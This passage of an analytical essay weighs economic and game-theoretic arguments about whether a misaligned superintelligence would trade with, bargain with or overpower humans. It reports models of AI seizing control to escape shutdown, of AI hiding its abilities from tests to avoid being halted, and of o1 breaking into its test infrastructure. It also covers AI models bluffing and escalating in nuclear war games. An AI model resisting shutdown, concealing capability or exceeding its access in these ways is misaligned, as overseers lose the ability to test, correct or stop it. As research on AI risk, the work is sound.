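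Technologists often reply that computing power will become far too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a world with much more AI would also be much richer, so it would have more valuable things for the AI to do. People in a society with an average income of $10 million might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, makes the argument more exact. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks that once AI can do every job, a human skill will be worth what the computing power needed to replicate it could earn in other uses. In Smith's example the human doctor does a fifth of the AI's work, so no one would pay her more than the $400 that a fifth of the AI's computing power could earn in engineering. That limit rises if computing power becomes more valuable in other uses, and falls if engineers find a way to do a doctor's work with less of it. If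 computing power became ten times as valuable and a doctor's work needed a hundredth as much of it, the limit would fall from $400 to $40, even though she would still have a comparative advantage in medicine.

Smith is right that no amount of AI can abolish comparative advantage, but wages can still fall, even while humans are the more capable workers. In one simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI firms less capable than the humans enter the market, and all fourteen humans keep their jobs. But the AI firms expand output, which lowers the price of that output, and the specialists' wages fall by 30 percent and the coordinators' by 46 percent. Restrepo is more hopeful. He finds that average wages would rise if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources, though workers would get a smaller share of total income. The pessimists' best arguments start from the fact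 that land and energy are scarce too.

Smith was writing about jobs, and he assumed that humans own the AIs. Katja Grace's essay on trading with ants considers an AI strong enough to rob us. She thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, not because we are so much stronger. She estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day, which is probably cheaper than paying a person. We can't force ants to do this work, and we can't tell them what we want or count on them to remember a bargain. An AI could talk to us, and even people with no useful skills could accept payment to move out of its way, which might use fewer of the AI's resources than fighting them.

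Grace is right that language would let us trade with ants, but she also concedes that ants can do things we can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything humans can. Even if humans and AI can talk, humans must still offer something useful to the AI that it can't get more easily elsewhere.

### Sunlight, land and horses

Yudkowsky doubts that humans would have anything worth trading for. He was replying to people who say that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached Earth would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not give you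 $77 just because he can afford it.

Even if Arnault wanted an Oreo cookie, he would not pay you the $77 for one if he could buy it elsewhere for less. In the same way, humans could trade their work for sunlight only if the AI could get more of what it values from that work than from using the sunlight itself. Yudkowsky thinks that would be odd. He writes that Europeans arriving in America did not always do best by trading with the people they found, because those people's labor "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

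His other example is horses. When cars and tractors arrived, horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something, but owners sent many of them to the glue factory because their work no longer paid for their hay. An owner can use comparative advantage to decide what work to give a horse, but only after deciding that the horse is worth keeping.

*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives the best reply to this analogy. Engines were roughly a hundred times better than horses at everything horses did, which left horses nothing to specialise in. An AI might be worth a thousand human software engineers but only two human economists, so people could specialise in the work where they lag least. Unlike horses, which couldn't drive tractors, people can also use new technology to produce more. Tabarrok also expects humans to own the AIs and to spend much of the income on things that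 other humans make. He worries more about moderately expensive robots with roughly human intelligence, which could take many jobs without making the world much richer.

Tabarrok's reasons are good for an economy where AIs obey their owners. In the doom argument, AIs don't obey, so the income from AI goes towards whatever they want. A misaligned AI would have no particular reason to spend it on restaurants and haircuts. The other two reasons remain, but Tabarrok himself says people could produce more and still earn less if prices fell faster than their output rose.

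Matthew Barnett, who rejects much of the doom argument, agrees with Yudkowsky about this theorem. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he argues that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food. One version of his model treats total output as

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1,

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (human and AI), *K* is capital such as factories and tools, and *W* is land. Competition sets the wage at what one more worker adds to output. Suppose that labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while the amount of land stays fixed. The wage is then multiplied by 1000^(−*c*), so if *c* is 0.2 it falls to a quarter of what it was. Technology would have to become four times as productive to make up for this.

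Barnett thinks technological progress might keep human wages up for many years. But technology has physical limits, and even 1 percent growth a year would multiply productivity by 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and labour became scarce again. AIs would remove that floor if they could do the same work on less energy than a human needs. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity, which is true as long as someone enforces their claim to the money.

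Smith anticipated most of this. His argument needs a limit that applies to AI but not to people, and energy doesn't qualify because people need it too. If more energy could be turned into more computing power, he writes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to run more AI. Markets have had similar effects before. In the late 1800s, India grew cash crops for export, which historians think worsened a famine that killed millions.

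Smith hopes that computing power will remain hard to make for reasons other than energy. For example, the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. He also expects governments to step in before anyone starves. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he said it could be read as an argument for limits on data centres, so that they never take too much of the land and energy people need.

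Steve Newman objects in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (2024) that this is politics and no longer economics. He also thinks Smith underrates how many inputs people and AIs would share. A surgeon needs an operating theatre and a driver needs a van. If an AI would get better results from the same theatre or van, giving it to a human is wasteful even if the human works for nothing. Explaining a job to a person may also take longer than having an AI do it.

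Smith and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both think the argument from trade fails if AIs compete with people for the resources people need to survive. Smith relies on governments to prevent that competition, and they might well succeed against companies that own obedient AIs. But whether governments could restrain a misaligned superintelligence is the point in dispute, so nobody can assume that they would.

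Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap, because it requires an AI that wants all the sunlight. He says that AI companies would replace an AI that was content with one solar panel, since more ambitious systems make more money. He also mentions OpenAI's o1 model, which found its test server broken during a hacking exercise, got into the system that ran the test, and started the server itself. This shows that o1 was persistent, but an AI can be persistent at a task without wanting unlimited energy. His point about companies is stronger, and more so as the number of developers grows, because a world with many AIs is more likely to contain at least one that wants everything. The others might try to stop it, though.

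### Taxing people instead of robbing them

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an AI with no rivals might let people live and work, because it can seize land and sunlight but not things that nobody has made yet. In his example, the AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc, which humans produce.

Suppose the AI would get 100 units of zinc by taking everything now, but only 10 in each later period, because people would have little reason to produce more. It could instead tax people 40 units every period, leaving them enough to keep producing. Taxing works out at least as well for the AI if it values a unit of zinc next period at least two-thirds as much as a unit today. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since it could make backups of itself and live indefinitely.

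Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could then produce just enough to live on, so that robbing them would hardly be worth the trouble. If the AI wanted more zinc, it would have to pay for it in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can neither punish nor escape, and that cares little about the future.

This argument shows that greed and overwhelming power do not automatically lead to slaughter. But Thompson does not give his AI the option of replacing the people. In a footnote, he appeals to comparative advantage, saying that the AI would have better uses for its computing power than producing zinc. The earlier problem with acres applies here too, because humans and their mines take up land and energy that the AI could give to machines.

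Suppose replacing people with machines uses 300 units of zinc, yields none in the first period, and yields 100 in every period after that. If the AI values next period's zinc at 90 percent of today's, taxing people forever is worth 400 units to it and replacing them is worth 600. If it values next period's zinc at only two-thirds of today's, taxing is worth 120 units and replacing people would lose it 100. A patient AI therefore gets rid of people in this example, whereas patience protects them in Thompson's version.

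### When exchange stops being enough

Whether an AI would gain from replacing humans depends on how well it could manage without them. Aydin Mohseni (2026) models this question in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. He takes the word "mutualism" from biology, where it means a relationship that benefits both species. He asks when humans would be better off than they were before AI, not just better off than if the AI attacked them.

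Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. The model uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The share of resources that humans get; the AI gets 1 − *x* |
| *s* | How productive resources are in human hands, with 1 as the level before AI |
| *b* | How well off humans were before AI |
| *x*ₕ | The share humans need to be as well off as before |
| *x̄* | The share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure |
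| *κ* | The AI's capability, meaning how much it achieves towards its own goal per unit of resources |
| *θ* | The AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human support |
| *α* | The AI's alignment, meaning the weight it puts on human welfare, from 0 to 1 |

Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e^(−*sx*), which rises with the human share of resources, *x*, but by less and less. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare, *b*, was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. With AI's help, they can reach the same welfare with a share of 1/*s*, so *x*ₕ is 1/*s*.

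Now take an AI with no alignment at all, so that *α* is 0. If it keeps everything and works alone, it produces *θκ*. If it gives humans a share *x* that is large enough to sustain their work, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). It gains from the second arrangement only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. Humans need more than *x*ₕ to be better off than before, and they need at least *x̄* to keep working. Exchange can therefore benefit both sides only if

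*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that *x*ₕ is 0.2, and that a share of 0.1 would sustain human work. The larger of the two shares is 0.2, so exchange fails once independence reaches 0.8. The next table shows the outcomes on either side of that point when *κ* is 100.

| AI's independence | What it produces alone | Largest share it could give up without losing | Human welfare at that share (0.63 before AI) |
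|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.85 | 85 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.05, too little to sustain human work | No exchange |

At an independence of 0.85, the AI still gains by paying people to work. People still have a comparative advantage and jobs, but they are worse off than before AI existed. Proving only that humans will have something to sell does not rule out this outcome.

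The condition does not depend on capability, because doubling *κ* doubles what the AI produces both with human help and alone, so the share it is willing to pay stays the same. An AI that can't run a power station without people has to keep paying them however capable it is, though a less capable AI with good robots may not have to.

The table shows the most that humans could get. Mohseni finds that competition between several AIs to work with humans could raise the human share to at most 1 − *θ*. Such competition is therefore valuable to humans while AIs still need them, but it brings them no income once *θ* reaches 1. Competition between humans lowers their share. If the AI can buy the same help from several groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. People who control something scarce, such as the supply of chips, could stay rich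 long after everyone else had lost their bargaining power.

An AI that could dictate terms might also pay people only the 0.1 that keeps them working. Human welfare would then be 0.39, even if the AI could do nothing without human workers, as long as refusing the offer would leave people no better off. Humans could get more by threatening the AI with losses, but only if those losses were large compared with what it could produce.

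Mohseni assumes without proof that AIs will become more independent as they become more capable. The assumption is plausible, since companies are trying hard to build robots and to automate the work of making chips. But AI might keep creating new tasks that it needs people for, in which case *θ* might never get close to 1.

A few very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted, such as the one between our cells and their mitochondria, which supply them with energy. Mohseni replies that these last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria altogether after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done.

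### How much an independent AI would have to care

When *θ* is 1, humans add nothing to what the AI produces, and every unit of resources they keep is a loss to its goal. They can then be better off than before only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni shows that, for any way of dividing the resources, its alignment must be at least

*α* = *κx*ₕ / (*κx*ₕ + *b*).

The top of the fraction is what the AI gives up by letting humans have the share they need. The larger it is compared with *b*, the more weight the AI has to put on human welfare to make the sacrifice worthwhile. If humans still need a share of 0.2, the results are:

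| AI's capability (*κ*) | What it gives up (*κx*ₕ) | Minimum alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.97 |

The minimum alignment approaches 1, which is perfect alignment, as capability grows, whatever units are used for human welfare and the AI's goal. Nobody could test a real AI and find that its alignment was 0.76, and the individual numbers mean little because they depend on those units.

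It does so only if the AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls goals insatiable if, as the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to humans who are just at their old standard of living. If human productivity kept pace with the AI's capability, the minimum would stop rising. With *κ* at 100 and *s* at 500 instead of 5, humans would need a share of only 0.002, and the minimum alignment would be 0.24 again. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that human productivity could keep pace for ever, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

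Mohseni also accepts that the AI's goals might be satiable. An AI that wanted a fixed number of paperclips, or that valued each extra paperclip less than the last, would give up little by leaving people enough to live on, so it might need only slight alignment to do so. But he argues that people probably want to be able to correct the AI as well as live comfortably, and that an AI with modest goals could still resist correction unless it cared about people to some degree.

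The same premise determines whether the size of the solar system could save us. Suppose the AI goes from using only the sunlight that reaches Earth to using all of the Sun's energy. The share that humans need becomes 2.2 billion times smaller, but if the AI values every unit of energy equally, the total becomes worth 2.2 billion times more to it. Sparing Earth then means giving up as much value as before, and the AI must be just as well aligned to do it. But if each extra unit of energy is worth less to the AI than the last, sparing Earth becomes a trivial sacrifice, and a slight fondness for humans might be enough.

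Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault is strongest for an AI that does not care about people at all. People spend tiny fractions of their wealth on things they care about only a little, and he agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he liked. But he argues that nobody knows how to make an AI care about humans even that much, so the argument is again about training.

Mohseni concedes that humans might also escape harm from an AI that didn't care about them at all. If it could get everything it wanted without touching anything that humans have, it might simply leave. Humans would lose its help but keep what they had before. This is a real possibility, but the AI would start out on Earth, running on chips and electricity that people also want. While it was here, it could make people poorer without attacking them, just by outbidding them for land and power.

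## Whether AIs and humans would strike a bargain instead of fighting

Matthew Barnett argues that an AI might make a deal with humans even if it gained nothing from trading with them, because war wastes resources and the attacker might lose. This is his second objection to the idea of a violent takeover, after his argument that power will stay spread among many AIs. He thinks that even an AI that could seize the world would probably do better to compromise, trade and get very rich within the law. And if humans are too weak to put up much of a fight, he says, they are also too weak to threaten the AI's power, so it would gain little by defeating them.

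Barnett relies on a standard result from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. Both sides know that war is destructive, so both would do better to agree in advance on a division that reflects their chances of winning.

### The deals that beat war

Fearon imagines two sides dividing something worth 1, such as a disputed territory. Suppose the two sides are an AI and humanity, and the winner of a war takes everything. The AI wins with probability *p*, and war costs the AI *c*ₐ and humans *c*ₕ. By fighting, the AI can expect *p* − *c*ₐ and humans can expect 1 − *p* − *c*ₕ. Both sides prefer peace if the AI's share, *y*, satisfies

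*p* − *c*ₐ < *y* < *p* + *c*ₕ.

As long as fighting costs something, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, however strong the AI is.

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | AI's share in deals that beat war | What humans keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 to 1 | 0 to 0.02 |

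In the middle row, if humans at first offered the AI only 0.4, it would expect to do better by fighting, which would give it 0.85 on average. But humans could expect only 0.05 from a war, so they would gain by raising their offer to 0.9. A strong reason to fight therefore doesn't explain a war by itself, and anyone who predicts one also has to explain why the weaker side won't offer enough to prevent it.

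Barnett is right to point out this gap in many takeover stories. But the bottom row shows that a bargain may be worth little to humans. In that case, both sides still do better with peace than with war, though humans get at most a fiftieth of what they and the AI are dividing.

The most that humans can get from a bargain is 1 − *p* + *c*ₐ. If the AI is certain to win a war, this is just *c*ₐ, so humans can demand at most what the AI would lose by exterminating them, as one reply to Barnett argues. They may get even less, because if the AI can make a final offer and refuse to discuss it, it can leave them barely better off than a war would.

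Exterminating humans, perhaps by spreading pathogens or destroying food supplies, might take an AI far fewer resources than keeping them alive. Housing everyone as densely as people live in Bangladesh would take about 4 percent of the world's land, and farming now takes about 44 percent of the habitable land. If the AI and humans divided the Earth's land, a 2 percent share for humans could not support the present population.

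Barnett has suggested that a tiny share of a vastly richer world could still leave people well off. That could be true eventually, but people have to eat while the AI economy is still growing, which is when an AI trying to expand quickly would value land and energy most.

His claim that the AI would gain little by winning depends on what the AI wants. Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the stakes, so the AI's cost, *c*ₐ, is large if it sees little to gain, even if war would hardly damage it. An AI with modest goals might well decide that fighting humans isn't worth it. But if an AI planned to use the solar system for a billion years and a war set it back by fifty, it would lose one part in twenty million of that time. Humans who were no threat themselves might also build another AI with different goals, which would give the first AI a reason to control them.

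Fearon also assumes that neither side likes gambling and that they can divide whatever they are fighting over. Even with something that seems indivisible, such as control of the world, the sides could take turns, pay each other or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Powell (2006) argues that when two sides fight over something indivisible, the difficulty is getting them to keep to an agreement. That leaves hidden information and promises they can't trust as the two main reasons rational sides might fight.

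### Hidden strength and bluffing

Suppose the AI thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning a war, while humans put its chance at 50 percent. Whoever wins, each side would lose the equivalent of 5 percent of what's at stake by fighting. The AI won't accept less than 85 percent, and humans won't give it more than 55 percent, so they can't agree. This happens whenever the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

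The two sides could try to settle the disagreement by showing each other what they know. But each side gains by appearing stronger than it is, so neither can trust the other's claims, and real proof may give away the means of winning. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but explaining its plan to the Russians could have ruined the plan. An AI that could break into military networks would have the same problem, since humans would repair any weakness it used to prove that it could.

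War can also result from a calculated gamble. Suppose both sides know that the AI would win with probability 0.9, but only humans know whether war would do them 0.02 or 0.08 in damage, and the AI thinks each is equally likely. It can safely demand 0.92, which humans will accept in either case. Or it can demand 0.98, which humans will accept if the damage would be 0.08 but will go to war over if it would be 0.02.

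If the AI would lose 0.05 by fighting, the bold demand is worth 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.915, so the AI does better with the safe one. If it would lose only 0.01 by fighting, the bold demand is worth 0.935. The AI then takes a 50 percent chance of war, even though it knows of a deal that humans would certainly accept. So when the AI can win with small losses, the most humans can get is reduced, and the AI is more willing to risk a fight.

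In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about how strong each side is. No one can turn a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Engineers can't read an AI's plans from its weights. Humans and AIs may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and people who think of AIs as mere tools may feel certain of beating them.

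Most of these reasons explain why humans would misjudge an AI. A very capable AI might judge humans quite accurately, and it could prove some of its strength by revealing abilities it could win without. But a bargain can fail when only one side is wrong, and humans might refuse a deal they would have accepted had they known the odds.

The AI may also have a reason to appear weaker than it is. Mohseni considers a case where humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are not too common, they all hide their ability as long as each loses less than (1 − *η*)*V* by hiding, where *V* is the value it places on continuing and *η* is the chance that a test reveals the hidden ability. With *V* at 100 and *η* at 30 percent, an AI would accept any loss below 70. This applies even to a well-aligned AI that values continuing. So a rule of halting capable AIs could make the tests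 it relies on useless, and catching an AI hiding its ability would not prove that it was misaligned.

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs roughly as powerful as humans. He says that models of strategic conflict don't apply to humans stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. So hidden information matters most while humans still have a fair chance of winning. There might be little doubt about who would win a fight against the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but humans would also have very little to bargain with.

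### Nuclear crises played by AI models

A war game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some evidence of how current models handle threats and offers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played one game against a copy of itself and the rest against the other two models. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

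The models often bluffed. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but once the crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, partly by striking opponents that had learned to expect restraint.

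Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. The more widely reported 95 percent, in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to threats and alerts. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents escalated its choices, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

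Payne's most relevant finding is that no model ever chose any of the eight options that gave something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, even when losing badly. The models sometimes became less violent, but they never offered the other side anything to stop fighting. Fearon's result shows only that a deal exists, and these models didn't look for one.

This is weak evidence about what a misaligned AI would do. There were only 21 games, and every one ended with a winner, which gives a losing player less reason to settle. There were no human players for comparison. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. The models were playing Cold War leaders in a text game with no real lives at stake. Still, the results count against assuming that an AI will find a peaceful deal just because it reasons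 well about its opponent.

### Promises that a stronger AI might not keep

Even if both sides know the odds exactly, a deal can fail because one of them can't credibly promise to keep it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. A common cause is an expected shift in power.

Suppose humans and an AI divide 100 units of resources this year and another 100 next year. The AI would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 percent chance next year. Each side loses 5 units in a war, and the winner takes everything for both years.

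If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 200 − 5 = 135 units. If they wait, the AI can demand 95 of next year's units, because humans could expect only 5 from fighting then. Even if the AI gives them all 100 units this year, they get only 105 by keeping the peace, so they do better to attack now.

The AI can expect only 0.3 × 200 − 5 = 55 units from a war now. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 140 units and the AI 60 to war. But under that deal humans would need to receive at least 40 units next year, when the AI could keep all but 5 units for itself. The AI would promise the 40 units now, but humans have no reason to believe it.

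In this example, the weakening side fears the peace it will have to accept later. Nobody is mistaken, and humans don't have to expect the AI to attack them. Fearon makes the same point about states, and it helps to explain some wars between them.

The AI may be the one that expects to lose power. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of winning this year, but a better safety method or a newer model will cut that to 10 percent next year. It can expect 0.6 × 200 − 5 = 115 from attacking now. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year and, if humans drive a hard bargain, 5 next year, for a total of 105, so it attacks. Barnett has admitted that this argument, in which a misaligned AI must act before it loses a temporary advantage, is considerably stronger than the other arguments for a sudden takeover. His main answer is to give AIs legal rights and a way to press their claims peacefully.

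Whether the two sides can strike a bargain depends on the size of the shift. If the AI's chance of winning rose from 30 percent to only 50 percent, it could demand 55 units next year. If it took 5 units this year and 55 next year, humans would keep 140, and both sides would do better than by fighting now. Neither would have to trust the other to accept a bad deal later. If AI improves gradually, humans and AIs might be able to renegotiate in small steps like this.

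Goldstein doubts that the steps will be small. He expects AIs to become stronger as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gaining new abilities suddenly, and thinks they may also improve themselves. Capability trends have been fairly smooth so far, which is some comfort, but a steady rise in general ability could still suddenly increase an AI's chance of winning, for instance when it first became able to disable its off-switch.

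An off-switch also makes it valuable to strike first. Suppose the AI would win 80 percent of the time if it attacked first but 40 percent if humans attacked first, and each side again loses 0.05 of the total by fighting. The AI will then keep the peace only if it gets more than 0.75 of the total, and humans only if the AI gets less than 0.45. No division satisfies both, although both would prefer an even split to a war in which they attacked at the same time. Fearon compares such a situation to two gunslingers who would each like to live in peace but would like even more to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't deter an attack, because the loser won't be there to retaliate.

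Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has often started a war between states by itself. Even in 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated that advantage, other disputes and political drawbacks mattered too. His caution probably applies less to an AI, because humans could end its existence permanently with one successful shutdown. But humans might need to switch off thousands of copies in different countries, in which case they would gain much less from acting first.

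Some compromises would shift power between AIs and humans. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, while one that humans allow to improve itself a little becomes stronger. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground gains a military advantage.

Goldstein also worries about how a war would be fought. Armies often limit their violence by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Each side expects the other to notice the same boundary, so it works without a formal agreement. Game theorists call such a boundary a focal point. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as an assurance game:

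| | AI limits the war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans limit the war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **Humans fight a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

With these payoffs, each side does better by holding back only if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that the other will too. In a war between humans, both sides have cities, civilians and prisoners at risk, so each can more easily expect the other to show restraint. An AI might have none of these. Its data centres could be inside human cities, and biological weapons that killed people would not affect it.

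Designers could create some of the missing boundaries. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of computers. These boundaries might help two sides that wanted to limit a war, but they would not stop a side that expected to win quickly and completely.

Readers of the forum introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* raised a different objection, that it treats humans as one side and AIs as the other. Goldstein replies that he discusses how AIs might begin to make decisions together, and that only some of them would need to, if that group was strong enough to compete with states. His reply is reasonable, but the argument is much weaker if each group of AIs also has human allies and AI enemies. A group that struck humans early would then also have to defeat those other AIs or persuade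 them to stay out.

### When the risk of shutdown makes takeover worthwhile

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would rather seize control than go on risking a shutdown. In his model, the AI earns one unit of reward at every step while it is running. At each step there is a chance, *h*, that humans switch it off for good. The discount factor, *γ*, is how much a unit of reward at the next step is worth to the AI compared with a unit now. If it cooperates, the AI can expect a total reward of

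1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *h*)).

If it seizes control, it gives up one step's reward and pays a cost *C*, but then it runs for ever. That is worth

*γ* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore gains by seizing control if doing so costs less than 48.75 steps of reward. An AI that cares less about the future would pay much less, even if it were in more danger:

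| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Value of takeover before its cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | None |

The AI in this model only wants to keep doing what it already does. It doesn't hate humans or want more resources, but a small risk of shutdown is enough to make it dangerous.

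However, Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds, and he leaves situations with several AIs or several groups of humans to future work. Critics of the doom argument object to these simplifications. Suppose a takeover succeeds with probability *s*, and the AI gets nothing if it fails. In the first case in the table, seizing control is then worth 99*s* − *C*. Even if *C* is zero, the AI is better off seizing control only if *s* is above about 51 percent. If *C* is 20 steps of reward, *s* has to be above about 71 percent. Rival AIs could therefore deter this takeover even if they were not certain to defeat it.

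But the result depends heavily on how patient the AI is. With a discount factor of 0.999 and the same risk of shutdown, cooperating is worth about 91 and a successful takeover is worth 999. If an attempt uses no resources, the AI does better on average by trying than by cooperating, even with a 10 percent chance of success. A few rivals might deter the first AI, but this more patient one would attack unless they were almost sure to stop it.

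Saklakov concludes that there can be no stable peace if the AI would lose nothing by seizing control, because humans would see this and try to shut it down first. But the humans in his model can only trust the AI or switch it off. They can't make it a better offer, and Fearon's argument depends on that option. If they reduced the chance of shutdown from 1 percent per step to 0.1 percent, the largest loss the first AI would accept to take over would fall from 48.75 to about 8. They could also reward it for cooperating. If it earned twice as much under human control as it would alone, it would prefer to cooperate even if the takeover itself involved no loss and was certain to succeed.

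The commitment problem applies to humans' promises too. These offers work only if the AI believes them, and while humans keep an off-switch, a new government or a frightened company might decide to use it despite earlier promises.

### Halting AI for want of a credible promise

Mohseni models what humans would do if they expected an AI to break its promises but could still stop it from becoming independent. Humans and the AI first make a deal while the AI still needs them. Humans then decide whether to allow the next stage of development. If they halt development, both sides keep what they have. If they allow it, the two sides bargain again, but the AI is now more capable, less dependent on humans and better able to get its way.

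Suppose each side now gets 50 units, and the next stage of AI development would increase the total from 100 to 1,000. The AI could give humans 100 units and keep 900, so both would be better off. But once it no longer needed them, it might give them only 10. Humans who expect this will halt development and keep their 50. Both sides then miss out on the possible gains, and neither can fix the problem by explaining the deal's benefits.

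Mohseni proves that if the AI could commit in advance to the share humans would later receive, humans would never halt development when both sides could have gained from continuing. Sufficient alignment would also prevent such a halt, because the AI would want to leave humans enough to make continuing worthwhile. Without commitment or sufficient alignment, humans halt when the later deal would make them worse off, and they have more reason to halt the more independent and powerful they expect the AI to become.

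Barnett uses the possibility of bargaining as a reason to expect peace, but bargaining between rational sides can also lead humans to stop AI development, much as Yudkowsky and Soares want. Mohseni treats humanity as a single party here, which leaves open whether humans could all agree to stop. A company that stopped alone would lose its share of the gains and might still face its rivals' AI.

A device that held the AI to its promise would be better for both sides than a halt, but it would have to keep working even if the AI became clever enough to try to defeat it. Humans might, for example, keep the ability to destroy resources the AI needed, and use it if the AI broke the deal. The threatened loss would have to remain large compared with what the AI could gain by breaking the deal, and the AI would have a strong reason to look for a way to disable the threat. Mohseni argues that humans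 should build such devices while they can still halt development, because any later agreement about them would reflect the AI's greater power.

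## Whether law and property rights would protect humans among stronger AIs

People who don't trust each other can still make deals because a court can punish whoever breaks them. Robin Hanson thinks law could keep the peace between humans and AIs in the same way, even if AIs become far more capable and never share human values. He argued this in *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009), after a workshop where most of two dozen experts agreed that future robots must have the right values.

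Hanson thinks it hardly matters what AIs want if they are not vastly more capable than humans, obey the law and get what they want by trading. He compares this to having to move to another country. You would want its people to pay well for your skills, sell you good things cheaply and leave you and your property alone. You probably wouldn't check how they had answered a survey about their values, and you wouldn't want them to be weak or stupid so that you could feel superior.

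Hanson compares the choice humans would face once AIs far outstrip them to picking a country to retire in. Retirees have no work to sell, so they rely on the locals to respect what they own. He expects humans to live comfortably on "retirement income" from their property if AIs keep the peace with humans using the same law they use among themselves. His argument could therefore survive even if AIs stopped needing human labour, since landlords and shareholders don't have to work to be paid.

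*What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Hanson, 2023) considers a revolt in which AIs seize only their freedom. Because AIs can multiply easily, Hanson expects competition to push their wages down to about what it costs to run them. Their former owners would lose little, and could still do well if they kept their other property. He is more concerned that wealth will flow to AIs and their owners while everyone else falls behind, since almost nobody owns an AI today. Property law would not help much there, because it protects only what people already have.

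### Why AIs might defend human property

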